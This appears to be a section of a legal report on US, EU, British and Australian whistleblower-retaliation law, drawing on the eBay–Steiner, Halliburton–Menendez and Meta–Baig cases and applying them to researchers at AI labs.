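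The federal crime closest to whistleblower retaliation is section 1513(e), which Congress added in 2002. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- someone gave truthful information about a federal offence, or a possible one, to a law enforcement officer;
- the accused knowingly took an action harmful to a person, which can include interfering with a job or livelihood;
- the accused did so with the intent to retaliate for that information.

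The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors did not use this section against eBay, likely because the facts did not fit it. Baugh's team harassed the Steiners over their articles. Popp posted more threats after the couple had gone to the police, but the law defines a law enforcement officer as a federal officer or someone acting for the federal government, and the Natick police were neither.

An AI-lab employee who truthfully told the FBI about her lab's part in an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have a good argument for protection under this section, because breaking into another company's computers can be a federal crime. This would be true even if nobody was ever charged over the attack. She wouldn't have to be a current employee, and the retaliation could be blacklisting as well as dismissal. The section would not protect her for telling a newspaper, METR, a member of Congress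 or California's attorney general. She also couldn't enforce it herself, since only prosecutors can bring the charge, and they have seldom used it against employers. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that such retaliation could support a civil claim under the racketeering laws, but those claims require a pattern of crimes and are hard to prove.

### The civil suit

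The Steiners sued in federal court in Boston in July 2021. They eventually named thirteen defendants: eBay, the three executives, the seven people convicted, a security contractor called Progressive F.O.R.C.E. Concepts (PFC), and Steve Krystek, who ran PFC. The claims included defamation, trespass, false imprisonment, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress and civil conspiracy.

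The Steiners also sued under the Massachusetts Civil Rights Act, which allows people to sue over interference with their constitutional rights by threats, intimidation or coercion. The court let this claim go forward, in a ruling quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The First Amendment restrains only the government, but the Massachusetts law also applies to private companies, which makes it unusually helpful to a critic. A researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't use California's equivalent in the same way, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Jones v. Kmart* (1998) that it does not extend limits on government to private parties.

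In December 2023 Saris dismissed Krystek from the case because the court had no jurisdiction over him. She also dismissed the claims for stalking, assault and negligent hiring. In August 2025 she removed PFC, which had supplied Zea to eBay, from the case. PFC's contract stated that its staff would be under its "direct and exclusive control", but in practice eBay had chosen Zea, supervised her and given her daily work, while PFC ran the payroll and issued a credit card. Saris therefore treated Zea as eBay's "borrowed servant", which meant that eBay, not PFC, would be responsible for her acts. Saris also found no evidence that PFC knew of the campaign or could have prevented it, since Baugh had hidden it from the firm. By the same reasoning, a lab that brings in outside investigators but directs their daily work could be responsible for them.

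eBay had its biggest success on defamation. The Steiners had originally listed 47 statements, and only one advertisement survived, the one that presented a married couple in their fifties at their address as looking for sexual partners. Saris held that readers would not take Popp's tweets as statements of fact because they were so abusive and badly written. Abuse can thus be too crude to be defamatory, and the Steiners needed other claims to cover it. She let a jury consider false imprisonment, although nobody had locked the couple in, because a campaign of stalking could have been meant to frighten them into staying at home.

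She also rejected a claim for nearly $5 million in lost consulting fees. Ina Steiner had worked as a consultant once, more than 25 years earlier, and said of her hourly rate that she "had to come up with a number". Anyone who claims to have lost work because of a smear needs better evidence, such as a withdrawn offer or a former client's records.

Civil conspiracy was how the Steiners hoped to reach executives who had never sent a parcel. Under Massachusetts law, the kind they alleged is not a separate wrong. It requires an underlying one, such as trespass, and makes other people liable for it if they agreed to a common plan or gave substantial help. Where the claim is one of help or encouragement, the claimant has to show that it was a substantial factor in causing the harm and that the helper had a wrongful intent. Saris decided that a jury could find this of all three executives, for different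 reasons:

- Wymer had sent Baugh a stream of messages that a jury could read as orders or encouragement, and had allegedly told him to "stick to [his] guns" after learning of the police inquiry.
- Jones apparently did not know what Baugh was doing, and Massachusetts courts have not decided whether deliberate ignorance is enough to make someone liable for helping. But a jury could find that her instruction to work "off the radar", and her decision not to ask questions, had encouraged him to break the law.
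- Wenig never discussed the Steiners with Baugh, as Baugh himself testified. But he had twice told Wymer to take Ina Steiner down, and Baugh said that without the executives' input he would not have given the couple "a second look".

These rulings allowed the claims to go to trial, but no jury ever decided them. They suggest that an executive who demands results from a security team and avoids learning its methods is taking a legal risk. However, the Steiners had unusually good evidence. eBay had already admitted the facts, and Baugh, who had earlier refused to testify to avoid incriminating himself, cooperated after his conviction. A whistleblower who sues over anonymous threats without a related criminal case would start with far less evidence.

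### The failed deal and the final one

The two sides announced a settlement in February 2026, shortly before a trial that Saris had expected to last six weeks. Willingham (2026) covered the settlement for the Associated Press in *Couple who got live insects, bloody pig mask mailed to them*. The settlement fell through because the parties could not agree on the written terms, according to Morton's *eBay, Former Executives Settle Cyberstalking Case for $55.7 Million*. In June the Steiners asked Saris to reopen the case, and she set a new trial for January 2027.

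They settled for good on 27 July 2026, for $55.7 million. Scalli Murphy Law's *eBay and Execs Settle Cyberstalking Case for $55.7 Million in Compensation* (2026), a press release by the couple's lawyers, gives the division:

| Who pays | To the Steiners | To charities |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | $46.15 million | $6 million |
| Devin Wenig | $2 million | $1 million |
| Wendy Jones | $500,000 | none |
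| Steve Wymer | $50,000 | none |
| Total | $48.7 million | $7 million |

News reports gave different totals because they counted different payments. The headline of Willingham (2026), *eBay will pay nearly $50 million*, refers to the couple's $48.7 million, which includes $2.55 million from the executives but excludes the payments to charities. eBay itself will pay $52.15 million. The other former employees settled separately on undisclosed terms. Morton reports that the Steiners had sought $700 million, but that figure included punitive damages, and a jury or an appeal court might have allowed far less.

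The settlement has no confidentiality clause, so the couple, unlike Martin Tripp after his settlement with Tesla, can still describe what happened to them. eBay also had to issue a public statement about the executives, which the lawyers' press release called "strongly-worded". *EcommerceBytes Publishers Settle Lawsuit with eBay* (Steiner, 2026) reproduces the statement, which condemns the employees who pleaded guilty and apologises to the couple. About Wenig, Wymer and Jones, it acknowledges only an "unprofessional tone" in their messages, to different degrees, which is a mild description given that one message demanded ashes.

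In Law360's *EBay, Former Execs To Pay $55.7M Over Couple's Harassment* (2026), Wenig says that the employees acted "deliberately" in secret and "without my knowledge", and that he is saddened by what the Steiners went through. He cites a law firm's review, the federal investigation and Baugh's sworn testimony. Baugh did testify that he and Wenig had never communicated about the couple, which supports Wenig's claim that he didn't know. The testimony is weaker support on the question of responsibility, because one of the messages that prompted Baugh to act originated with Wenig.

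### Why whistleblower law played no part

The Steiners never worked for eBay, so laws against retaliation by an employer did not protect them. They also weren't whistleblowers in the usual sense, because they published news and opinion for online sellers rather than reporting crimes to a government agency. The articles that enraged eBay's executives were about a pay packet, a pub and a lawsuit. The couple relied on criminal and civil laws that protect everyone, which worked because the harassment was extreme, the culprits left evidence and prosecutors took an interest. Outside critics of AI labs, such as the non-profits that received OpenAI's subpoenas, would have to rely on the same laws, though a subpoena is far less extreme than the box of cockroaches sent to the Steiners.

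Employment law might have helped someone inside eBay. According to Saris, none of Baugh's subordinates complained through the company's reporting channels. The Steiners blamed this on a culture of fear, alleging that Baugh stabbed chairs and made analysts watch graphic videos. In California, where the team was based, the Labor Code forbids employers from punishing employees for refusing to take part in a crime. If an analyst had been fired for refusing to order the spiders, she could have sued.

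## Halliburton and Anthony Menendez: how US employment law treats harm short of dismissal

In February 2006, Anthony Menendez's manager at Halliburton, the Texas oil-services company, forwarded an email revealing that Menendez had reported the company to the SEC, and Menendez's colleagues began to avoid him. Halliburton did not dismiss him, demote him or cut his pay, but nearly nine years later a federal appeals court upheld a finding that disclosing his identity was illegal retaliation.

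### An email to fifteen people

Menendez joined Halliburton's Houston office in March 2005 as a director of accounting research and training. The Fifth Circuit's *Halliburton, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2014) describes what happened next. In July he circulated a memo arguing that the company was recording some revenue in breach of accounting rules. His manager, the chief accounting officer Mark McCollum, told him the memo was good but he was not a "team player". Halliburton ordered a new study, which found in October that the company's accounting was proper, and McCollum declined to meet Menendez about it again.

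On 5 November Menendez complained confidentially to the SEC. He also kept raising his concerns inside the company, and a vice-president who saw no merit in them suggested that he take them to the board's audit committee. The committee's policy promised confidentiality, except for disclosures that served the company's interests. On 4 February 2006 Menendez emailed the board from his work account, under his own name.

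Four days later the SEC told Halliburton to keep documents for an investigation. The SEC did not name its source, but Halliburton's general counsel, Bert Cornelison, had read Menendez's email to the board and guessed it was him. He told McCollum and others to preserve records because "the SEC has opened an inquiry into the allegations of Mr. Menendez". McCollum forwarded this instruction to fifteen members of the team, including Menendez.

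Menendez had in effect accused these colleagues of fraud, and most of them now avoided him. He came to the office only occasionally, and in March he asked for paid leave, which Halliburton granted. In September the SEC decided to recommend no action against the company. Menendez resigned in October, after accepting a consulting job at a law firm while on leave.

Menendez began his legal case in May 2006 with a complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that receives retaliation complaints under many federal laws. OSHA dismissed it. An administrative law judge, who hears such disputes for the department, then ruled against him twice. The judge first found that being named had not harmed Menendez enough, but the department's Administrative Review Board disagreed and sent the case back. The judge then accepted Halliburton's explanation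 that it had named Menendez to show him that it was addressing his concerns. In case the Board overruled him again, the judge suggested damages of $1,000 or, if that was too little, $30,000.

The Board overruled him and awarded Menendez $30,000 for emotional distress and damage to his reputation. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the award on 12 November 2014, eight and a half years after the complaint. The law also lets an employee who wins recover legal fees.

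Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Rejects En Banc Rehearing of Halliburton Decision* (2015) reports that the Fifth Circuit voted 8 to 7 in March 2015 against rehearing the case. Three of the seven judges in the minority wrote that, under the court's earlier decisions, an employer did not retaliate merely by disclosing a whistleblower's name, and that ostracism was not an adverse action. Proskauer (2014), a law firm that mostly represents employers, warned that the ruling created risks even for companies acting "conscientiously and in good faith". The worry is reasonable, since the judge who heard the witnesses believed that Halliburton meant no harm, but Cornelison could have told staff which documents to keep without mentioning Menendez.

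### What would deter a reasonable worker

The court used a test from *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006) to decide whether the email was an adverse action. Sheila White, a forklift driver and the only woman in her department at a Memphis rail yard, complained that her foreman had treated her badly because of her sex. The railway moved her to dirtier, harder work on the tracks and later suspended her without pay for 37 days over Christmas, though it eventually paid her for that time. The railway argued that the new work was within her job description and that the suspension had ultimately cost her nothing.

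The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for White. It held that an act counts as retaliation if it is "materially adverse", meaning that it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining of discrimination. Minor slights do not count, but the circumstances can make a small act serious. For example, not inviting an employee to lunch is usually lawful, but it may be unlawful if the lunch is a weekly training session that helps people get promoted.

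In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court made it easier to sue over a discriminatory job transfer by requiring the worker to show only some harm. It kept the stricter test for retaliation claims.

To see how the test works, suppose a researcher at a publicly traded AI company tells the SEC that executives hid a failed safety test from investors. She still works there. Two weeks later, the company names her in a post on its official account and says she mishandled confidential data.

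A court would consider how the prospect of such a post would affect a reasonable colleague who also knew about the failed test and had not yet reported it. The colleague would know that recruiters search for candidates' names, that the few companies doing this kind of work all care about secrecy, and that her confidentiality agreement would probably stop her from publishing the records that could clear her. Most people would at least hesitate to report. Menendez's claim succeeded over an email that went to fifteen people and did not accuse him of anything, so a public accusation of misconduct should easily meet the legal standard. It does not matter that the real researcher was undeterred, because the standard is whether a reasonable worker would be deterred.

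The answer changes if the company posts only that it disclosed the test in its annual report and that the researcher misread the results. A reasonable worker expects an employer to dispute a serious allegation, and would probably report anyway. Accusing the researcher of misconduct without naming her might not help the company much if her colleagues and the press could easily work out whom it meant.

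The truth of the accusation matters later, when the company has to show that it would have published the post even if she had never gone to the SEC. Companies very rarely announce an engineer's misconduct by name, so this one might struggle to find a comparable case.

The administrative judge and the Review Board accepted the same facts about Menendez but reached opposite conclusions under this test. The Fifth Circuit held that how a reasonable worker would react is a legal question, so appeal judges can decide it without deferring to the judge who heard the evidence. Other courts had already treated similar exposure as serious. In 2010, for example, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a supervisor could deter others from complaining by posting an employee's discrimination complaint on the office intranet.

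### The rest of a Sarbanes-Oxley claim

Menendez sued under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A worker has to prove four things:

1. The worker made a report that the law protects.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The worker suffered an adverse action.
4. The report was a "contributing factor" in that action.

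The law protects a worker who reasonably believes that the conduct she reports breaks an SEC rule, a federal law on shareholder fraud, or the laws against mail, wire, bank or securities fraud. She does not have to be right. Menendez won even though the SEC took no action against Halliburton. The law covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, but not to a newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims of two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a reporter.

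The employer must normally be a publicly traded company or one of its subsidiaries or contractors. That covers Google and Meta, but not an AI lab that has no registered shares or other duty to file reports with the SEC. Someone at a private lab may have a claim under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that she must have reported a breach of securities law to the SEC before the retaliation. Dodd-Frank provides double back pay, but its list of remedies does not mention distress or reputation, so it is of little use to a worker who keeps her salary but has her reputation damaged.

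Under section 806 a company may not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass, or in any other manner discriminate against" a worker. A manager can therefore break the law by making a threat he never carries out, or by harassing someone whose pay and job title stay the same.

The phrase "in the terms and conditions of employment" limits these verbs. Title VII, the discrimination law in White's case, has no such phrase in its section on retaliation, which is one reason the Supreme Court extended that section to harm outside work. The Court gave the example of the FBI refusing to investigate death threats against one of its agents. Halliburton argued that section 806 does not cover such harm. The Fifth Circuit declined to decide, because everything that happened to Menendez concerned his job. A detective who follows a whistleblower's family at weekends might therefore fall outside section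 806, even if the company hired him.

Halliburton also argued that Menendez had to prove a "wrongfully-motivated" connection between his complaint and the email. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and the Supreme Court reached the same view ten years later in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a mortgage-securities researcher at UBS, told his manager that its traders were pressing him to slant his research, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he had to show that his complaint contributed to the dismissal, but not that UBS acted out of hostility.

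In 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, threw out Murray's jury verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The appeals court found this too broad because a factor must actually have contributed. The Fifth Circuit had used nearly the same wording in Menendez's case, but the stricter test would probably not have changed his result, since the email named him as the author of the allegations.

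If the worker proves all four elements, the employer can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the report. It must show this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the worker has to meet. Showing that it could have acted for a lawful reason is not enough. A lab that dismissed a researcher for using disappearing messages would need evidence that it would have dismissed them even without the report, such as earlier dismissals for the same thing.

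**Time limits.** The worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to complain to OSHA. Menendez filed his complaint after three months. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision after another 180 days, the worker can move the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The filing deadline is hard to apply to a discrediting campaign. Courts in discrimination cases usually give each separate act, such as a demotion, its own deadline, but treat a long course of harassment as one wrong if part of it falls within the period. A worker who waits to see whether the rumours stop may lose her claim over the most damaging rumour.

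An employee who wins a retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can get their job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs. Halliburton argued that the Act allows no money for distress or lost reputation. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the Act provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". Threats and harassment usually cause distress but no loss of pay, so it would be odd for the law to forbid them and offer no compensation for distress. But the Act does not provide punitive damages, and the $30,000 awarded to Menendez is a trivial cost to a company of Halliburton's size.

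An employer cannot force a worker to arbitrate a claim under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In a 2025 order in a case brought by a worker named Luong, the federal trial court for the Northern District of California noted that it had sent his two state-law claims to arbitration but kept the Sarbanes-Oxley claim. No such exemption applied to Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute over a severance contract.

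### Attaullah Baig and what Meta's managers knew

Halliburton did not dispute that it knew about Menendez's reports, since its own email mentioned them. Most employers are more careful about what they put in writing, and a worker who cannot show that the people who acted against them knew about the report loses, even after proving the rest of the claim.

Attaullah Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from 2021 until Meta dismissed him in February 2025. That September he filed a 115-page *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) against Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and four other managers. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) begins the story with a September 2021 test of WhatsApp's defences. Baig says the test showed that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' personal data without leaving a trace. In October 2022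 he gave senior managers a list of six failures, including about 100,000 hijacked accounts a day, and he later wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel. He says that over two years managers marked down his performance, micromanaged him and sabotaged his projects.

Before Meta dismissed him, Baig told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC and told the company that he had complained to OSHA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

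Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance, and that several senior engineers had independently judged his work to be below expectations. In a statement reproduced in NDTV's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures* (2025), WhatsApp vice-president Carl Woog called the case a "familiar playbook" in which a dismissed worker goes public with "distorted claims". Meta also said that Baig was a lower-level engineer who had exaggerated his role, and that OSHA had dismissed his first complaint after finding no retaliation. OSHA's finding is evidence for Meta, but it does not bind a court.

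Baig's first obstacle was the subject of his reports. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed his suit but let him try again. Many of his warnings concerned a 2020 Federal Trade Commission privacy order against Facebook, and breaking that order is not in itself shareholder fraud. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) quotes Beeler's finding that the complaint lacked "sufficient facts" to show that he had reported breaches of SEC rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) adds that he had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. An AI researcher would have the same problem if she warned managers that a model was dangerous without mentioning what the company had told investors.

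Baig rewrote the complaint. By September, the judge had accepted that he plausibly alleged making protected reports about SEC rules, and let part of the case continue (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then challenged the second element, arguing in October that even the fourth version of the complaint failed to show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

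This argument is strong in a large company, where the people who receive a report and the people who write performance reviews may never speak to each other. On 27 November the judge nevertheless ruled for Baig, finding that he had plausibly alleged that Meta and three executives "knew about or suspected" his reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). Suspicion had also been enough in the Halliburton case, where Cornelison only guessed who had gone to the SEC.

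The ruling came 21 months after Baig lost his job, and it decided only that his allegations, if true, would amount to a claim. He still has to prove them. A former executive at the software company Salesforce failed to prove his claim in 2026. He had objected to what he considered misleading claims that a new product worked in "real time". According to Berkman (2026), in *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim*, the judge accepted that the executive reasonably believed shareholders could be misled. But the executive lost without a trial because he could not show that the company knew he was making a protected report. A manager may mistake an executive's complaint about marketing copy for an ordinary disagreement.

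A worker who reports through an anonymous hotline is less likely to suffer retaliation, but if she does, she will struggle to prove that anyone knew the report was hers. A company's own leak inquiry can help her if investigators searched internal messages for the source and concluded it was her, because their records would show what the company suspected and when. She would need a court order to see those records.

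### When the employer answers for colleagues

The Halliburton ruling treated the company's own disclosure as the adverse action and the shunning as its foreseeable result. It did not make the company liable for every snub. The Fifth Circuit gave weight to the message coming from the boss, because employees could read it as a warning or as permission to treat Menendez differently. The company had also criticised Menendez for not being a team player, so isolation could damage his career as well as his social life.

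If colleagues act without such a prompt from a manager, the worker has to rely on the ordinary rules for harassment at work, which the Supreme Court summarised in *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013). The employer is generally responsible for harassment by a supervisor, meaning someone with the power to hire, fire, demote or make similar decisions, unless it can prove a limited defence. It cannot use this defence if the supervisor used that power against the worker, for example by demoting her. If the harasser is an ordinary colleague, the worker has to show that the employer was negligent, which usually means that it knew or should have known about the harassment and did not take reasonable steps to stop it.

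Several appeals courts apply the same approach when colleagues retaliate against someone for complaining. In *Hawkins v. Anheuser-Busch* (2008), workers said a colleague had set fire to property after women complained about him. The Sixth Circuit set three conditions for holding the employer liable. The retaliation must be bad enough to deter a reasonable worker from complaining, managers must have known or had reason to know about it, and they must have condoned or encouraged it or responded so inadequately that they appeared indifferent.

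At an AI lab, a researcher whose colleagues call her a traitor in a company chat channel would do well to tell a manager in writing, because the company would then have to act or risk liability. If it warned the colleagues promptly and the abuse stopped, she would probably have no claim against it, however unpleasant the episode was. She would have more difficulty with anonymous posts on a forum such as Blind, because the company may not be able to find out who wrote them.

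### After the job ends

Many discrediting campaigns start after the target has left the company, as the one against Wigand did. Retaliation laws usually protect an "employee", and companies have argued that this term doesn't cover former employees.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument under Title VII in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997). Shell had dismissed Charles Robinson, who then filed a discrimination charge. When he applied for work elsewhere, Shell gave him a bad reference, which he said was retaliation for the charge. The Court unanimously held that "employees" in the section on retaliation included former employees. It noted that other parts of the law plainly used the word for people who had lost their jobs, such as those seeking reinstatement. It also reasoned that an employer could otherwise deter complaints about a dismissal by threatening to ruin the person's job prospects.

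The decision does not automatically apply to other laws, and appeals courts disagree about whether it applies to the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that cheat the federal government. That law could matter if, for example, an engineer reported that an AI lab had lied to a federal agency about the security of a model the agency was buying.

In *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), the Tenth Circuit held that the Act protects only people who are employees when the retaliation happens. Debbi Potts had resigned as director of a college campus in Wyoming and signed an agreement not to disparage the college. She then complained to its accreditor, and the college sued her. The court noted that the Act's list of forbidden acts begins with discharge, demotion and suspension, which can happen only to someone with a job. It read "threatened" and "harassed" the same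 way because the list ends with the phrase "in the terms and conditions of employment".

The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States ex rel. Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021). David Felten, a medical researcher, said the hospital had fired him for reporting illegal payments to doctors, and then blocked his applications to dozens of other institutions by disparaging him. The judges followed *Robinson* by two votes to one. They noted that the Act offers reinstatement, which only a former employee can need, and that some terms of employment, such as confidentiality, continue after a person leaves. The Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal, so a blacklisted engineer in Michigan can sue under the Act while one in Colorado cannot. Neither ruling binds courts in California, where most of the leading labs are based.

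The Labor Department's Sarbanes-Oxley regulations define an employee as someone "presently or formerly" working for the company. That helps a former worker, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. She would also have to show that a smear affected the terms of a job she no longer had. A bad reference or a warning to another employer has a clearer link to work than an insulting statement to a newspaper.

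Timing therefore affects what a dismissed whistleblower can recover. If a listed company fired a researcher on Thursday and accused her of theft on Friday, a judge who followed the Tenth Circuit's reasoning might let her bring a retaliation claim only over the dismissal. She could still use the accusation as evidence of why the company fired her, and she could sue for defamation if it was false.

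### A regulator that can act on fear itself

In all these cases, an individual has to show that her employer took a specific action against her because of a specific report. The nuclear industry has similar rules. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act lets workers at plants and their contractors complain to the Labor Department if they face retaliation for raising nuclear safety concerns. The report can be about danger alone, without any fraud on investors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can also fine an operator for retaliation or suspend its licence. Its rules forbid contracts that stop staff from bringing it safety information, much as SEC Rule 21F-17 protects reports about securities law.

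The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also monitors the workplace as a whole. In a 1996 policy statement, it said it expected its licensees to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which people feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. If inspectors find that staff in a department are afraid to speak up, the NRC can send a "chilling effect letter" asking the company to explain the problem and say what it will do about it. The NRC can do this without proof of who started a rumour or what a manager intended. Evidence can come from confidential interviews, staff surveys and the number of workers who take concerns to the NRC without telling the company first.

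The best-known case is the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In March 1996 *Time* put George Galatis, an engineer who had challenged the plant's handling of spent fuel, on its cover. All three reactors were out of service by the end of that month, mainly because of doubts about whether the plant matched its approved design. That October the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to produce a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and to pay for an independent team to oversee it. No reactor restarted until the summer of 1998, so the plant went more than two years without income, and one reactor never reopened. The NRC lifted the order in 1999.

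In a more routine example, the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority in March 2016 about its Watts Bar plant. The NRC had concluded that some staff in the operations department, which runs the control room, did not feel free to raise safety concerns. It required the Authority to provide a written response and a plan.

This approach is limited because the 1996 policy statement is not legally binding and a letter is a mild sanction. Workers still have to go to the Labor Department for compensation, which the NRC does not provide. Millstone also suggests that a regulator can fail for years to notice that workers are afraid, because staff who fear retaliation may not trust an inspector either. Companies commission many of the surveys themselves, so they have an incentive to avoid hard questions.

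The NRC's influence also depends on its power to keep a reactor shut. No US agency licenses AI labs. The AI whistleblower bill pending in Congress would give workers another individual claim but would not give a regulator power over the workplace. Outside assessors could ask a lab's staff whether they feel free to report a dangerous test result, but they would need the lab's permission.

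## European, British and Australian laws that name harassment and reputational harm

Anthony Menendez had to persuade American judges that an email naming him was harmful enough to count as retaliation. Some laws elsewhere settle part of that argument by naming the harms. The European Union's whistleblower directive lists harassment, blacklisting and damage to reputation among the actions it prohibits employers from taking, and Australia's Corporations Act also names harassment and damage to reputation. British law uses only the word "detriment", but judges read it widely enough to include a hostile letter. In the leading British cases about public statements, the claimants proved harm but lost on the question of why the employer had spoken.

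### Who can use the EU directive

An EU directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so a worker in Dublin sues under Irish law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) gave governments until December 2021 to comply. Many were late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five countries, including Germany, to pay fines.

The directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. Besides employees, it covers former staff, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. An outside evaluator who tests a lab's models under contract would probably qualify. According to a note by the Council of the EU, protection extends to "facilitators" who help someone to report, such as a colleague who helped to write the report, and to connected people who might suffer retaliation in a work-related context,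 such as a spouse who works for the same company.

The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. She can report to her employer or directly to a public authority. Going to the press is riskier because the directive protects public disclosure mainly when an authority has failed to act in time, when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or when reporting to the authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. A private conversation with a safety group such as METR fits none of these routes unless the company has appointed the group to receive reports.

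### What the directive forbids

Article 19 requires the member states of the European Union to prohibit "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts. It gives fifteen groups of examples. Several match forms of punishment that leave a person's job intact or begin after the job has ended:

| Harm named in Article 19 | What it might cover at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| "Coercion, intimidation, harassment or ostracism" | Colleagues shun a researcher after a manager tells them that she reported the lab |
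| A negative performance assessment or reference | A manager marks her work down, as Attaullah Baig alleges that Meta's managers did |
| Harm to reputation, "particularly in social media" | An executive posts that a former researcher is a thief |
| Blacklisting through a formal or informal agreement across an industry | Several labs agree not to hire her |
| Early termination of a contract for goods or services | The lab drops an evaluator who reported it |
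| Psychiatric or medical referral | The lab sends her for a psychiatric assessment to cast doubt on her report |

The blacklisting entry is narrow because it depends on a sector-wide agreement. A former boss's quiet warning to one other company would more easily fall under the entries on references or reputation.

The directive also defines retaliation as occurring in a work-related context, which narrows what its reference to social media covers. It applies if a lab's executives or press staff attack a whistleblower online, but not if a stranger like Michael Lissack does so for his own reasons. The definition includes indirect acts, so a company that encouraged strangers to attack a whistleblower could still be responsible.

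### Court cases and penalties under the directive

Article 21 shifts the burden of proof. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it has to prove that there were "duly justified grounds" for it. Baig has had to argue for more than a year about which of Meta's managers knew of his reports. Under the directive, it would largely be up to the employer to show that its decision had nothing to do with the reports.

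The presumption covers only the reason for an act, so it does not help her to identify an anonymous harasser.

Article 21 also requires countries to offer interim relief, meaning a temporary order while the case continues. A judge might restore a worker's pay or order a company to take down a post. How easily a worker can get such an order depends on national law. It may help the worker more than compensation years later, since a public accusation probably does most of its damage in the first few weeks.

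Companies also sue whistleblowers. Under Article 21, someone who reports properly is not liable for defamation, breach of confidentiality or disclosure of trade secrets as a result. She can ask the court to dismiss such a suit if she had reasonable grounds to believe her report was necessary to reveal a breach. The article does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking a colleague's account to get evidence, and it would probably not have protected Martin Tripp, because he went to reporters before he approached a regulator.

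Under Article 24, workers cannot sign these rights away, even in an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. A clause like the one in Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance contract therefore could not stop a worker from reporting a breach to an EU authority, though it might still stop the worker from promoting a memoir about unpleasant but lawful conduct.

Article 23 requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for anyone who hinders a report, retaliates, brings a vexatious lawsuit or unlawfully reveals a whistleblower's identity. It also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. National governments set the amounts. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, retaliation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of €250,000. Spain can fine a company up to €1 million. These fines are small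 for a leading AI company, but the risk of prison might well worry individual managers in Ireland.

### The link to the EU's AI Act

The directive covers only the areas of EU law that its annex lists, such as financial services, product safety and privacy, unless a country extends it to others. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came later and adds itself to the list. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

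Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the AI Act the month before, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package delayed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Nothing reported about the package suggests that it moved the date for Article 87. The delays still reduce Article 87's effect because a company cannot breach a duty that has not started, although the directive also protects reports of breaches that are very likely to happen.

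Protection may in practice arrive later than August in some member states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the AI Act. A country whose whistleblower law lists the covered EU rules one by one may first have to add the Act to its list.

Whistleblowers can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission opened an online tool for this in November 2025. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool accepts reports in any official EU language about these companies and about systems the AI Office supervises directly. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reports that users can receive updates and answer questions while remaining anonymous. A separate complaints tool does not allow anonymity.

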